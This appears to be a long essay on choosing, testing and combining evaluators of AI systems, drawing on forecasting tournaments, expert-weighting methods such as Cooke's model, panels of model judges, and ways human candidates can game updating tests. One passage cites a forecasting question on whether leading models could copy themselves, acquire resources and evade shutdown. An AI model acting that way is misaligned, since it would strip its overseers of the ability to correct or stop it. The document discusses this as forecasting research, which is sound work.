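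Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation for the lack of movement. They argue that it would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence like good Bayesians, but is easier to understand if they were looking for confirmation and had little fear of being proved wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, where their forecasts would be scored. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

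Participant fatigue probably contributed. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. One participant describes waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory.

The Institute's next project made low effort a less likely explanation. In it, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. Karger says that even the best of these questions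 would be expected to narrow an initial gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one.

One of those questions was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics thought this had about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. If it did happen, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. That is a strong response to a single report, with a likelihood ratio of about 10, but they would still be 99% confident that no catastrophe was coming. An organisation that hires evaluators with such low priors can expect them to reach reassuring conclusions even from alarming findings, without making any mistake in updating.

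Much of the disagreement was also about timing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The groups were much further apart in their forecasts of the risk by 2100, though both thought powerful AI would probably exist by then.

### Who was right in the short run

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about test scores by June 2025 on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about the year in which AI would win gold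 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The experts gave the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The Olympiad result alone gives a ratio of about 4, and someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts by probably something close to that. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, which is far too high because the outcomes aren't independent. They all happened because models improved faster than expected.

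The climate questions suggest another explanation for the experts' success on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes a year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, but it came only in AI. Six questions are too few to tell whether the experts understood AI better, or whether specialists tend to be optimistic about technology and were lucky in one field.

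Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public, by comparison, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Subject knowledge and general forecasting skill therefore seem to have helped about equally. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, although many of the questions concerned slow trends or rare events, which those rules tend to predict well.

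Short-run accuracy was also unrelated to people's views on long-run risk, with all correlations close to zero. We therefore can't infer from the superforecasters' poor showing on AI benchmarks that their extinction figures were too low, or from their good record in geopolitics that the figures were right.

Specialists can also badly underestimate how fast AI will progress. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a study with 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but AI had already reached it in early 2025. Their expertise was in biology, and the question depended at least as much on how fast AI was improving.

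The tournament also shows a problem with selecting people by agreement. Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, and in both groups the people with high scores gave lower estimates of risk. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' lead came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, since both groups were equally good at predicting the experts. The superforecasters were also more doubtful of fast progress in AI. Someone who used these scores in 2022 in place of the unknown answers would have favoured the group that turned out to have underestimated AI progress more.

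### When good forecasters start from a poor prior

A forecaster who updates well but starts from a poor prior takes longer to reach the right answer. On the Olympiad question, the experts started at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, so the experts' odds were almost exactly four times as high. If both groups had updated perfectly, the superforecasters would always have needed one more piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to match the experts. The experts would have needed two such pieces to get past 50%, and the superforecasters three.

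An evaluator's starting estimate matters less when the job supplies more evidence. An evaluator who follows one developer for a year may see dozens of informative results, so a head start worth one piece of evidence soon stops mattering. An auditor with two weeks and four useful documents may finish on the wrong side of 50% because their starting estimate was poor. People who revise well but start with poor estimates are therefore a safer choice for long assignments than for short ones.

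More recent forecasts show superforecasters catching up with experts. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. At the panel's launch, the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found few differences between the experts and superforecasters, but where they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer. The question asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

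| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Median year for artificial general intelligence | 2050 | 2047 |
| Median year for AI to manage eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half the gap in nine months. On the last two questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. (The dates for general intelligence assume that it arrives before 2100, and those for software tasks require success 80% of the time.)

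These results don't establish that superforecasters are better at updating their beliefs. They started lower, so they had further to move if the evidence pointed to a large impact, and nobody yet knows the true answer for 2040. Individual changes also partly cancel out in the averages, since 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. Some of these changes may be noise, like the differences that appear when raters score the same item twice.

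In 2022, months of argument from specialists hardly changed the superforecasters' views, but months of events later changed them a good deal. This comparison is only suggestive, because the questions and many of the people were different. It would fit people who discount others' opinions and respond to results, which is a reasonable temperament for an evaluator. It also suggests that a screen should present candidates with findings, because people with this temperament could seem stubborn if they were given somebody's arguments instead.

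The panel's "experts" are a mixed group, which makes the comparison harder to apply to AI evaluation. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. An economist on the panel may know less about how models work than a superforecaster who has followed the field as a hobby.

Even people who follow AI full time have struggled to keep a steady view. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* describes well-known AI forecasters moving their predicted dates for general intelligence earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. Such reversals can be rational if the news also reversed. But they mean that an expert's prior goes out of date quickly, so a selector who tested somebody's knowledge of AI in 2024 should test it again.

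An organisation can also improve people's priors directly. On questions like those in the tournament, a generalist who reads a two-page briefing on recent test scores and the rate of improvement starts with priors much closer to a specialist's. A briefing helps less with Nora's problem, because its writer would have to foresee that the program might crash.

### What rules ask of evaluators

Regulators have begun to require outside scrutiny of AI developers, and their requirements mostly concern expertise and independence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for developers of the most capable models to use suitably qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and for evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. That would favour Owen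 over Nora, which is sensible, but the code doesn't call for any measure of how well evaluators revise their conclusions.

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Independence removes one reason to ignore bad news, the fear that the developer will object. An independent auditor can still ignore evidence for other reasons, as Finn ignored the reassuring search of the training data.

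Standards for financial audits address updating more directly. The International Standards on Auditing, which many countries use, require auditors to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically. If new information contradicts the evidence behind an auditor's assessment of risk, the auditor must revise the assessment. But the standards don't specify how large the revision should be, and they include no test of whether auditors get it right. The recency effects in the previous section came from experiments on auditors, so professional status evidently doesn't guarantee good revision.

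Under the same standards, an auditor who lacks specialised knowledge, for instance about the value of a mine, can bring in a specialist, but must first consider whether that person is competent and objective. The auditor remains responsible for the opinion. An AI audit could divide the work the same way, with Owen estimating how much more likely a crash is from a capable model and a strong updater combining his estimate with the other evidence. METR has already consulted both kinds of people. For *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), it worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about how AI might speed up its own development.

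### A knowledge threshold, then a test of updating

If one person has to do the whole job, the selector can test knowledge first and updating second. Adding the two scores would be a mistake, because excellent updating doesn't compensate for misjudging which way the evidence points. Nora makes that error, so she would do more damage if she updated more confidently.

The knowledge test should resemble the judgements the job requires. Candidates could read ten findings from real evaluations and estimate how often each would occur if the claim being evaluated were true, and how often if it were false. The answer key can come from specialists who have discussed and reconciled their own answers, or the selector can use findings with measured frequencies. To pass, a candidate must correctly judge whether a finding supports the claim or counts against it nearly every time, and roughly how strongly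 most of the time. The selector shouldn't also require a degree unless the law requires one.

Screening red-teamers also requires a task in which they search for planted flaws. For work that requires clearance, it makes sense to run the cheap tests before an expensive background check, if the test material isn't secret.

The pass mark on the knowledge test should be as low as the job allows, because every candidate it removes leaves fewer people to choose from on the second test. Suppose an organisation has 60 applicants for 10 places and uses ten staged files, with the reliability of 0.71 guessed at earlier. If 50 people pass the knowledge test, the best 10 on the files will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the average applicant in true updating skill. If only 12 pass, the best 10 will average about 0.25 above. These figures assume that skill follows a bell curve and is unrelated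 to knowledge. A demanding list of credentials can therefore cancel most of the benefit of measuring judgement.

In the second stage, half of the files can state how often each finding occurs, and candidates can estimate the frequencies themselves for the other half. Someone who does well only when given the frequencies can combine evidence but can't judge its strength, so the knowledge test was probably too easy to pass. If a candidate makes the same errors on both sets, they have trouble revising their beliefs, and more training in the subject is unlikely to fix that.

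Nobody appears to have tried this design on AI evaluators. In a small first trial, an organisation could take past audits in which the truth later came out, give them to people who passed only the knowledge test and to people who passed both tests, and compare how accurate their final probabilities were. If the second group did no better, the staged files would have added nothing to a good test of knowledge.

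## How to weight and combine the evaluators chosen

An organisation that has chosen several good evaluators still has to turn their answers into one. Suppose three auditors, Pia, Quinn and Rosa, read the same evidence about whether a safeguard has a serious flaw. Their probabilities are 90%, 60% and 30%. A plain average gives 60%. If Pia has the best record and Rosa the worst, the organisation might prefer weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

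0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69

| | Combined probability | Brier score if there is a flaw | Brier score if there is no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

The unequal weights gain 0.13 if there is a flaw and lose 0.23 if there isn't. They do better on average only if claims like this one are true more than 64.5% of the time, which is the midpoint between the two combined probabilities. One claim can't show whether that is the case, so the organisation needs to look at many earlier claims for evidence that Pia's answers deserve the extra weight.

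### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A plain average of the auditors' forecasts already scores much better than the auditors do on average. If there is a flaw, the auditors' Brier scores are 0.02, 0.32 and 0.98, which average 0.44, while the averaged forecast scores 0.32. If there is no flaw, their scores average 0.84 and the averaged forecast scores 0.72. Averaging improves the score by 0.12 either way, because the gain depends only on how far apart the forecasts are.

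The same holds for real estimates. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2011), students guessed the calories in various foods. Single guesses were off by 91 calories on average, the average of two guesses by 74, and the average of six by 55.

Better weights should improve on equal weights, but someone has to estimate them. Suppose Pia's squared errors average 1 and Quinn's average 1.5, and their errors are independent. The ideal weights are 0.6 for Pia and 0.4 for Quinn, which give an average squared error of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so the ideal weights reduce the error by only 4%. Estimated weights do better than equal weights only if Pia's falls between 0.5 and 0.7.

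If errors follow a bell curve and the organisation estimates the weights from test questions, its chances are roughly these:

| Test questions | Chance that the estimated weights beat equal weights |
|---|---|
| 10 | 48% |
| 20 | 65% |
| 40 | 81% |

Simple averages of forecasts keep beating sophisticated weights, a pattern economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes research showing that estimated weights are often further from the ideal than equal weights are. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of work, adds that the possible gain from better weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. Newer methods haven't changed this much. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network that learned to combine two forecasting methods beat their plain average in only 49 to 59% of cases, depending on the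 dataset.

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the usual tests exaggerate the puzzle because they often fail to detect a better combination. They also show that more efficient ways of estimating the weights avoid the problem where feasible. But an organisation with ten test questions has too little data for any method to help much.

### Cooke's classical model

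The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known system for weighting experts unequally. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Experts first answer test questions about quantities in their field whose true values only the analyst knows. For AI evaluators, one question might be how many of 500 attacks got past a safeguard. For each question, experts give three values that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

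These three values create four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts how often the truth fell in each band and calculates

T = 2N × the sum over the four bands of s × ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values in a band and p is the share there should have been. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large, using a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

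With 20 questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Sam's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, which give him a calibration score of 0.62. Tess is more overconfident, and her counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 give her a score of 0.006.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question it is the sum over the bands of p × ln(p / r), where r is the share of the plausible range that the band covers. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, values of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, and values of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. An expert's weight is then proportional to

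calibration score × information score

or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions. If Sam always gave the wide ranges and Tess the narrow ones, Sam would still get about 20 times her weight, and a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude her.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions, about 12 per study. They repeatedly set the weights using 80% of a study's questions and scored the panel on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and typically produced a combined score 1.63 times as high. This is better evidence than an earlier comparison in which Cooke's weights won 44 of 45 cases. As *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning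 for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, that comparison scored the weights on the same questions used to set them.

The newer comparison still uses Cooke's scoring formula, which may favour his weights. The improvement came entirely from narrower ranges. The panel's average calibration score was lower with Cooke's weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54).

For single best estimates, the weights seem to matter less than how the analyst combines the answers. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct answer was 200. Averaging the experts' middle values gave 533, but combining their full ranges and taking the middle of the result came close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, averaging middle values gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining ranges with equal weights,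 and 1.65 times as large as combining them with one version of Cooke's weights. Cooke's weights therefore reduced errors by only about 12% compared with equal weights, apparently on the same questions that were used to set the weights.

The weights can also be very unstable. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of those eight received all of the weight in some sets and none in others.

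Cooke and colleagues answer that experts do differ. They shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and found that the original panels varied more than chance could explain. They conclude that equal weights can't be as good as performance weights. That doesn't follow. In the earlier example, Pia really is better than Quinn, yet weights estimated from ten questions would do worse than equal weights slightly more often than not.

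Having few questions is therefore a serious weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The problem is worse when the questions are related. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated perfectly calibrated experts and found that a test meant to reject 5% of them could reject up to 68% when the questions shared a common cause. Calleo estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If an organisation asked twenty questions about one model and the model turned out to be unexpectedly capable, that single surprise could make good evaluators look badly calibrated.

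### Contribution weights

Cooke's model scores each person separately. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead ask how much worse the group would have done without that person:

contribution = group's Brier score without the person − group's Brier score with the person

The organisation averages this over every settled question the person answered and drops anyone whose average is zero or negative. It weights the others in proportion to their contributions. On the claim about the safeguard, the results would be:

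| | Forecast | Contribution if there is a flaw | Contribution if there is no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | 0.9 | +0.285 | −0.315 |
| Quinn | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rosa | 0.3 | −0.195 | +0.405 |

Quinn contributes nothing because the average of the other two is also 60%. The method mainly rewards people for being right when the rest of the group is wrong, so it would pick out a lone auditor who spotted an omission in a developer's report, while a proxy score would penalise that auditor. But unlike a proxy score, the method can only be used when the answers are known.

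Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 volunteers who forecast current events, and then on professional economic forecasts covering 13 years. The method beat equal weights and weights based on each person's accuracy. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) applied it to a multiyear geopolitical tournament and also got favourable results. About 90% of the volunteers in the first test never revised their forecasts, so the method found useful forecasters with almost no information about how they updated.

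This method suits a stable group that answers many of the same questions, such as red-teamers who predict which reported failures will reproduce. The volunteers each needed at least ten settled questions to be included in the main analysis. Auditors would rarely have that many, and a person's contribution would change whenever the panel's membership changed.

### Small selected groups

A simpler option is to rank people by past accuracy, keep the best few and weight them equally. This uses the track record only for ranking, so it avoids estimating a precise weight for each person.

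A few evaluators are often enough because evaluators tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose that all evaluators are equally accurate and any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5. If one evaluator's squared error is 1, the average of k evaluators has a squared error of 0.5 + 0.5/k, which is 0.6 for five and 0.505 for a hundred. The first five therefore provide about 80% of the benefit of averaging all hundred. A selected five would beat the whole hundred if their individual squared errors were more than 16% lower than everyone else's.

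*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small elite crowds beat larger ones, both when people stated probabilities and when they traded in a prediction market. But selecting an elite crowd requires a large pool. The psychologist Jack Soll, who helped develop the method, says in the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that it is meant for cases with 30, 40 or perhaps 100 people. A rating firm has that many candidates. With a panel of four auditors, dropping two would lose much of the benefit of averaging, and a few test questions might well lead the organisation to drop the wrong two.

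### Inferring error rates from disagreement

Raters label thousands of items, usually with no answer key. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate their error rates anyway in 1979. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Treat the majority's label for each item as provisionally correct.
2. Calculate each rater's error rates against those labels, separately for safe and unsafe items.
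3. Use the error rates and the overall share of unsafe items to recalculate the probability that each item is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose 20% of outputs are unsafe, so the starting odds are 0.25. Uma flags 90% of unsafe outputs and 10% of safe ones, so a flag from her has a likelihood ratio of 9. Vic's rates are 60% and 30%, so a flag from him has a ratio of 2. Wes's rates are 70% and 5%, so the ratio when he doesn't flag an output is 0.30 / 0.95, or 0.32. If Uma and Vic flag an output and Wes doesn't, the odds that it is unsafe are 0.25 × 9 × 2 × 0.32, about 1.4, which is a probability of 59%. A majority vote would have labeled the output unsafe without showing how close the decision was.

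The method needs many items that several raters have labelled, and it assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If most raters share a mistake, the method treats it as the correct answer and assigns high error rates to the raters who disagree, however consistent they are when they rate an item twice.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that Dawid and Skene's method can produce poor probabilities when the judges are language models, which often make the same mistakes. On JudgeBench, 38 model judges voted on which answer in each pair was correct. The method picked the right answer 70.9% of the time, against 70.4% for a majority vote. But its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.56, compared with 0.39 for the majority vote and 0.50 for always saying 50%. Counting the same mistake many times as independent evidence would make the method far too confident. On RewardBench, where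 the judges were more accurate, its Brier score was 0.14, against 0.20 for the majority vote.

### Panels of model judges

Models can answer hundreds of test questions cheaply, so the shortage of data that makes weights unreliable for people is less of a problem for models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) adapted Cooke's idea to panels of models answering exam questions. They used 20% of the questions in each subject to set the weights and the other 80% to test them. A model's weight depended on the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so confident mistakes lowered its weight sharply.

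| Panel and benchmark | Best single model | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, MMLU | 93.8% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Three strong models, MMLU-Pro | 87.8% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 93.5% | 92.1% | 94.3% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 88.0% | 83.8% | 87.8% |

The weights helped most on the mixed panel with the harder questions, where they raised accuracy by four percentage points over equal weights. Even there, the best single model was slightly more accurate than the weighted panel, so most of the benefit came from limiting how much weak models lowered the panel's accuracy.

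Li reports that keeping weak models in a panel of judges can give better probabilities than removing them. The study compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the most accurate three, five or ten, on four benchmarks. Before calibration, selecting the best judges worked better. On JudgeBench, the best three were right 80% of the time and the full panel 74%. Li then calibrated the full and selected panels, using items with known answers to fit a curve that corrects over- and underconfidence. After that, the full panel beat the best three and the best five on all four benchmarks. The best ten did slightly better than the full panel on one benchmark, where two of the judges did worse than chance.

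In theory, adding judges can't make an ideal combiner do worse if it has an accurate model of how they err. A judge who is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, because you can reverse the verdicts. Only a judge who is right exactly half the time adds nothing. Disagreement from weaker judges can also show that an item is difficult.

But Li's results look too good. Li measures log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The full panel's loss on JudgeBench was 0.016 after calibration, which means it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%. One correction curve seems unlikely to do that for a panel that had been right 74% of the time. Majority voting's loss after calibration was also nearly the same on three benchmarks, at 0.020 to 0.023, although its accuracy before calibration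 was 70% on one and 90% on another. One possible explanation is that the data listed the right answer in the same position in nearly every pair, so the curve learned the position. An organisation should repeat the comparison on its own items, with the answer order shuffled, before relying on the result.

Li recommends using at least 30 items with known answers and removing judges whose verdicts are often unreadable or reliably worse than chance. Adding weak judges without any calibration would probably make a panel worse.

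### Can revisions supply the weights?

All of these methods need either known answers or a great many shared items, and a small panel of auditors has neither. Revisions are attractive because they are available immediately. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) proposes giving more weight to people who don't change their estimates when they see what others think.

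They reanalysed an experiment in which 144 people, in groups of 12, estimated six quantities. On some questions, participants then saw either everyone's estimates or the group's average, and could revise their own. Madirolas and de Polavieja measured how far each person moved:

social weight = (log of second estimate − log of first estimate) / (log of group's estimate − log of first estimate)

Someone who says 200, sees a group estimate of 400 and changes to 283 has a social weight of 0.5, while someone who keeps their original estimate has a weight of zero.

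One question was the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, which is 734 km. The whole crowd's estimate was 302 km, while those who resisted social influence gave 714 km. Madirolas and de Polavieja suggest that many people pictured a straight line, about 288 km long, while the resisters had a better method or remembered the figure.

The results on the other questions were weaker. The resisters estimated that 624 rapes were recorded in Switzerland, much closer to the true figure of 639 than the crowd's estimate of 257, and they were somewhat closer than the crowd on assaults. On population density, the main method found no distinct group of resisters, though a second method did. Neither method found one on the last two questions. The main method's cut-offs were also chosen by searching the reported data for groups whose estimates differed significantly from the crowd's.

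The crowd's estimate was too low on all four successful questions, so the participants who moved least may have been more accurate simply because they had guessed high. A few very high guesses pull an average up. With the spread in these data, the average that some participants saw would have been about 2.6 times a typical guess, and therefore closest to the high guesses. *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017) found that people are less sensitive to others' estimates when those estimates are close to their own, so high guessers may have moved least because the average was near their own guess.

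A later experiment removed that link. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, asked 602 people how many objects were in a jar, then showed each person an invented group average, chosen at random between half and double that person's own guess. The 231 people who ignored it were no more accurate than the others. This fits the less interesting explanation, but the reason could also be that some people have special knowledge about borders and nobody has any about jars.

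In other experiments, reported in *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups* (2020), people who kept their estimates started out slightly more accurate than those who compromised, but they lost this advantage when only the compromisers improved in the second round. Auditors also often answer yes-or-no questions. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) reports that confidence on such questions is sometimes associated with being right and sometimes with being wrong.

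Resistance is therefore at best a sign of a good first estimate, much like small changes in the forecasting tournament. It doesn't identify people worth trusting in general, because mostly different people resisted on different questions. Weighting by resistance would also give full weight on every question to someone who ignores all evidence.

Scores from a staged-evidence test would be a better source of weights, because the designer knows how far each answer should have moved. Nobody seems to have tested this. With only ten files per person, an organisation could reduce the risk by setting each weight halfway between the estimate and an equal weight. In the earlier example, an estimate of 0.75 for Pia would do worse than equal weights, but the halfway value of 0.625 would do better.

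### Why people move too little

Research on advice-taking suggests that most people who stand firm are making a mistake. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel showed students five other people's guesses after each of their first calorie guesses. The students kept their own number 52.5% of the time. Although they had six guesses to draw on, they cut their average error only to 76 calories, about what averaging two guesses achieves.

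A different group of students saw six guesses without learning which food they were about. Their average error was 66 calories, lower than that of the students who knew the food, although they were less confident. Having their own opinion seems to have stopped the students who knew the food from using other people's guesses.

Structured group protocols try to help people make better use of each other's views. In a typical one, experts answer privately, see each other's answers and reasons, discuss the differences and answer privately again. The organiser averages the second answers. In another protocol, SHELF, a facilitator helps the group agree on a single set of probabilities. Second-round answers often improve, as the students' did, but discussion can also lead a group to converge on a mistake. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes conflicting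 findings and argues that the result depends on how the first estimates are distributed.

If evaluators only exchange numbers, the organisation can average the first round itself, since people tend to give their own view too much weight. Exchanging reasons can achieve more than any set of weights. Nora and Owen, who read a program's crash in opposite ways, ended at 25% and 67%, which average 46%. If Owen explained what the crash meant, Nora should accept his reading and move to 67% as well. The organisation should keep both rounds of answers so it can later check which round was more accurate.

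### When to show a colleague's forecast

Evaluators may also stick to a judgement to protect their reputations. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) models this mathematically with two experts who each report twice and receive new private evidence in between. The experts are rewarded for how able they appear once the truth is known. More able experts revise their first report when new evidence contradicts it, while less able ones are tempted to repeat it because changing their minds could make them look less competent.

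Suppose the organisation shows one expert, Xena, her colleague's first report before she revises her forecast. If her colleague agreed with her, she may repeat her forecast even though her new evidence points the other way. The organisation then can't tell whether her second report reflects that evidence.

Lukyanov's solution is for the organisation to reveal some agreements and no disagreements. Silence is then mild evidence that the colleague disagreed. If Xena thinks there is a 60% chance that her colleague agreed, and the organisation reveals half of all agreements, silence lowers that chance to 43%. She has less reason to defend her first forecast, so if her new evidence contradicts it, she reports the change. Under the best policy, the organisation reveals just enough agreements to make less able experts willing to revise after silence. With two colleagues, it can get a similar effect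 by telling Xena only when both agree with her.

The gain is small. In one example, the policy produced about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing every report. The gain also depends on experts giving honest first reports. The model has another equilibrium in which experts ignore their evidence, so no feedback policy helps.

The best policy also changes when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If missing a problem is nine times as bad as a false alarm, showing experts nothing until they have revised works better than revealing some agreements. For auditors looking for a dangerous flaw, a miss may well be that much worse than a false alarm, so they should probably submit their revised probabilities before they see anyone else's.

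## How a test of updating can be gamed or can favour people who are easily swayed

Evaluators who know how an organisation scores them may try to raise their score instead of improving their judgement. A dishonest candidate who knows little more than the formula can easily manipulate most of the updating measures described earlier.

### A bad start on purpose

An organisation that rewards improvement gives people a reason to begin with a forecast they don't believe. Suppose Yara thinks there is a 70% chance that a safeguard has a flaw. Her expected Brier score depends on what she reports first:

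if she reports 70%: 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42

if she reports 0%: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.40

She can give her real belief at the end, so the lie adds 0.98 to her expected improvement even if she learns nothing.

The correction for headroom suggested earlier, which compares candidates with others who started at the same place, doesn't protect against candidates who misreport their starting point. Dan, who went from 90% to 95%, finished 0.01 above the average for candidates who started at 90%. If he had pretended to start at 50%, he would have finished 0.25 above the average for that starting point, well ahead of Eve's 0.10.

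Some athletes already underperform on purpose in a computerised test of mental performance that they take while healthy. Their later results are compared with this first score to show whether a concussion has affected them, so a low first score makes it easier to return to play. The test's manual cites a study that caught 89% of people who underperformed on purpose, but Butler University reports that two of its researchers, Amy Peak and Courtney Raab, found that only half were caught.

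### Splitting one change into several

Suppose Zane reads a report that moves him from 50% to 80%. He can enter 80% at once, or enter 60%, 70% and 80% a minute apart.

| | One change | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, including the first | 2 | 4 |
| Average size of change | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Squared movement | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Excess movement | 0 | −0.06 |

His judgement is the same in both columns, but the second column makes him look like the tournament's most accurate forecasters, who made small, frequent changes. Splitting updates can also hide real faults. Someone who jumps from 50% to 90% and back to 60% has excess movement of 0.24. If they enter each change in three equal steps, the excess falls to 0.07.

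### Performing open-mindedness

Questionnaires about open-mindedness are even easier to game. Their scores were poor predictors of accuracy even among volunteer forecasters, and job applicants have much more reason to exaggerate. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* quotes the statement "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." Any applicant can guess which answer the employer wants. Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues (2025) add in *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test* that such scales mostly measure whether people accept the norms of good thinking, which doesn't show that they follow them.

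Most research on faking concerns personality questionnaires. *Testing personality in student selection* cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which the same people answered with and without something at stake. Their scores were moderately higher with something at stake. People also differ in how much they exaggerate. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* estimates that 32% of US job applicants exaggerate their good qualities.

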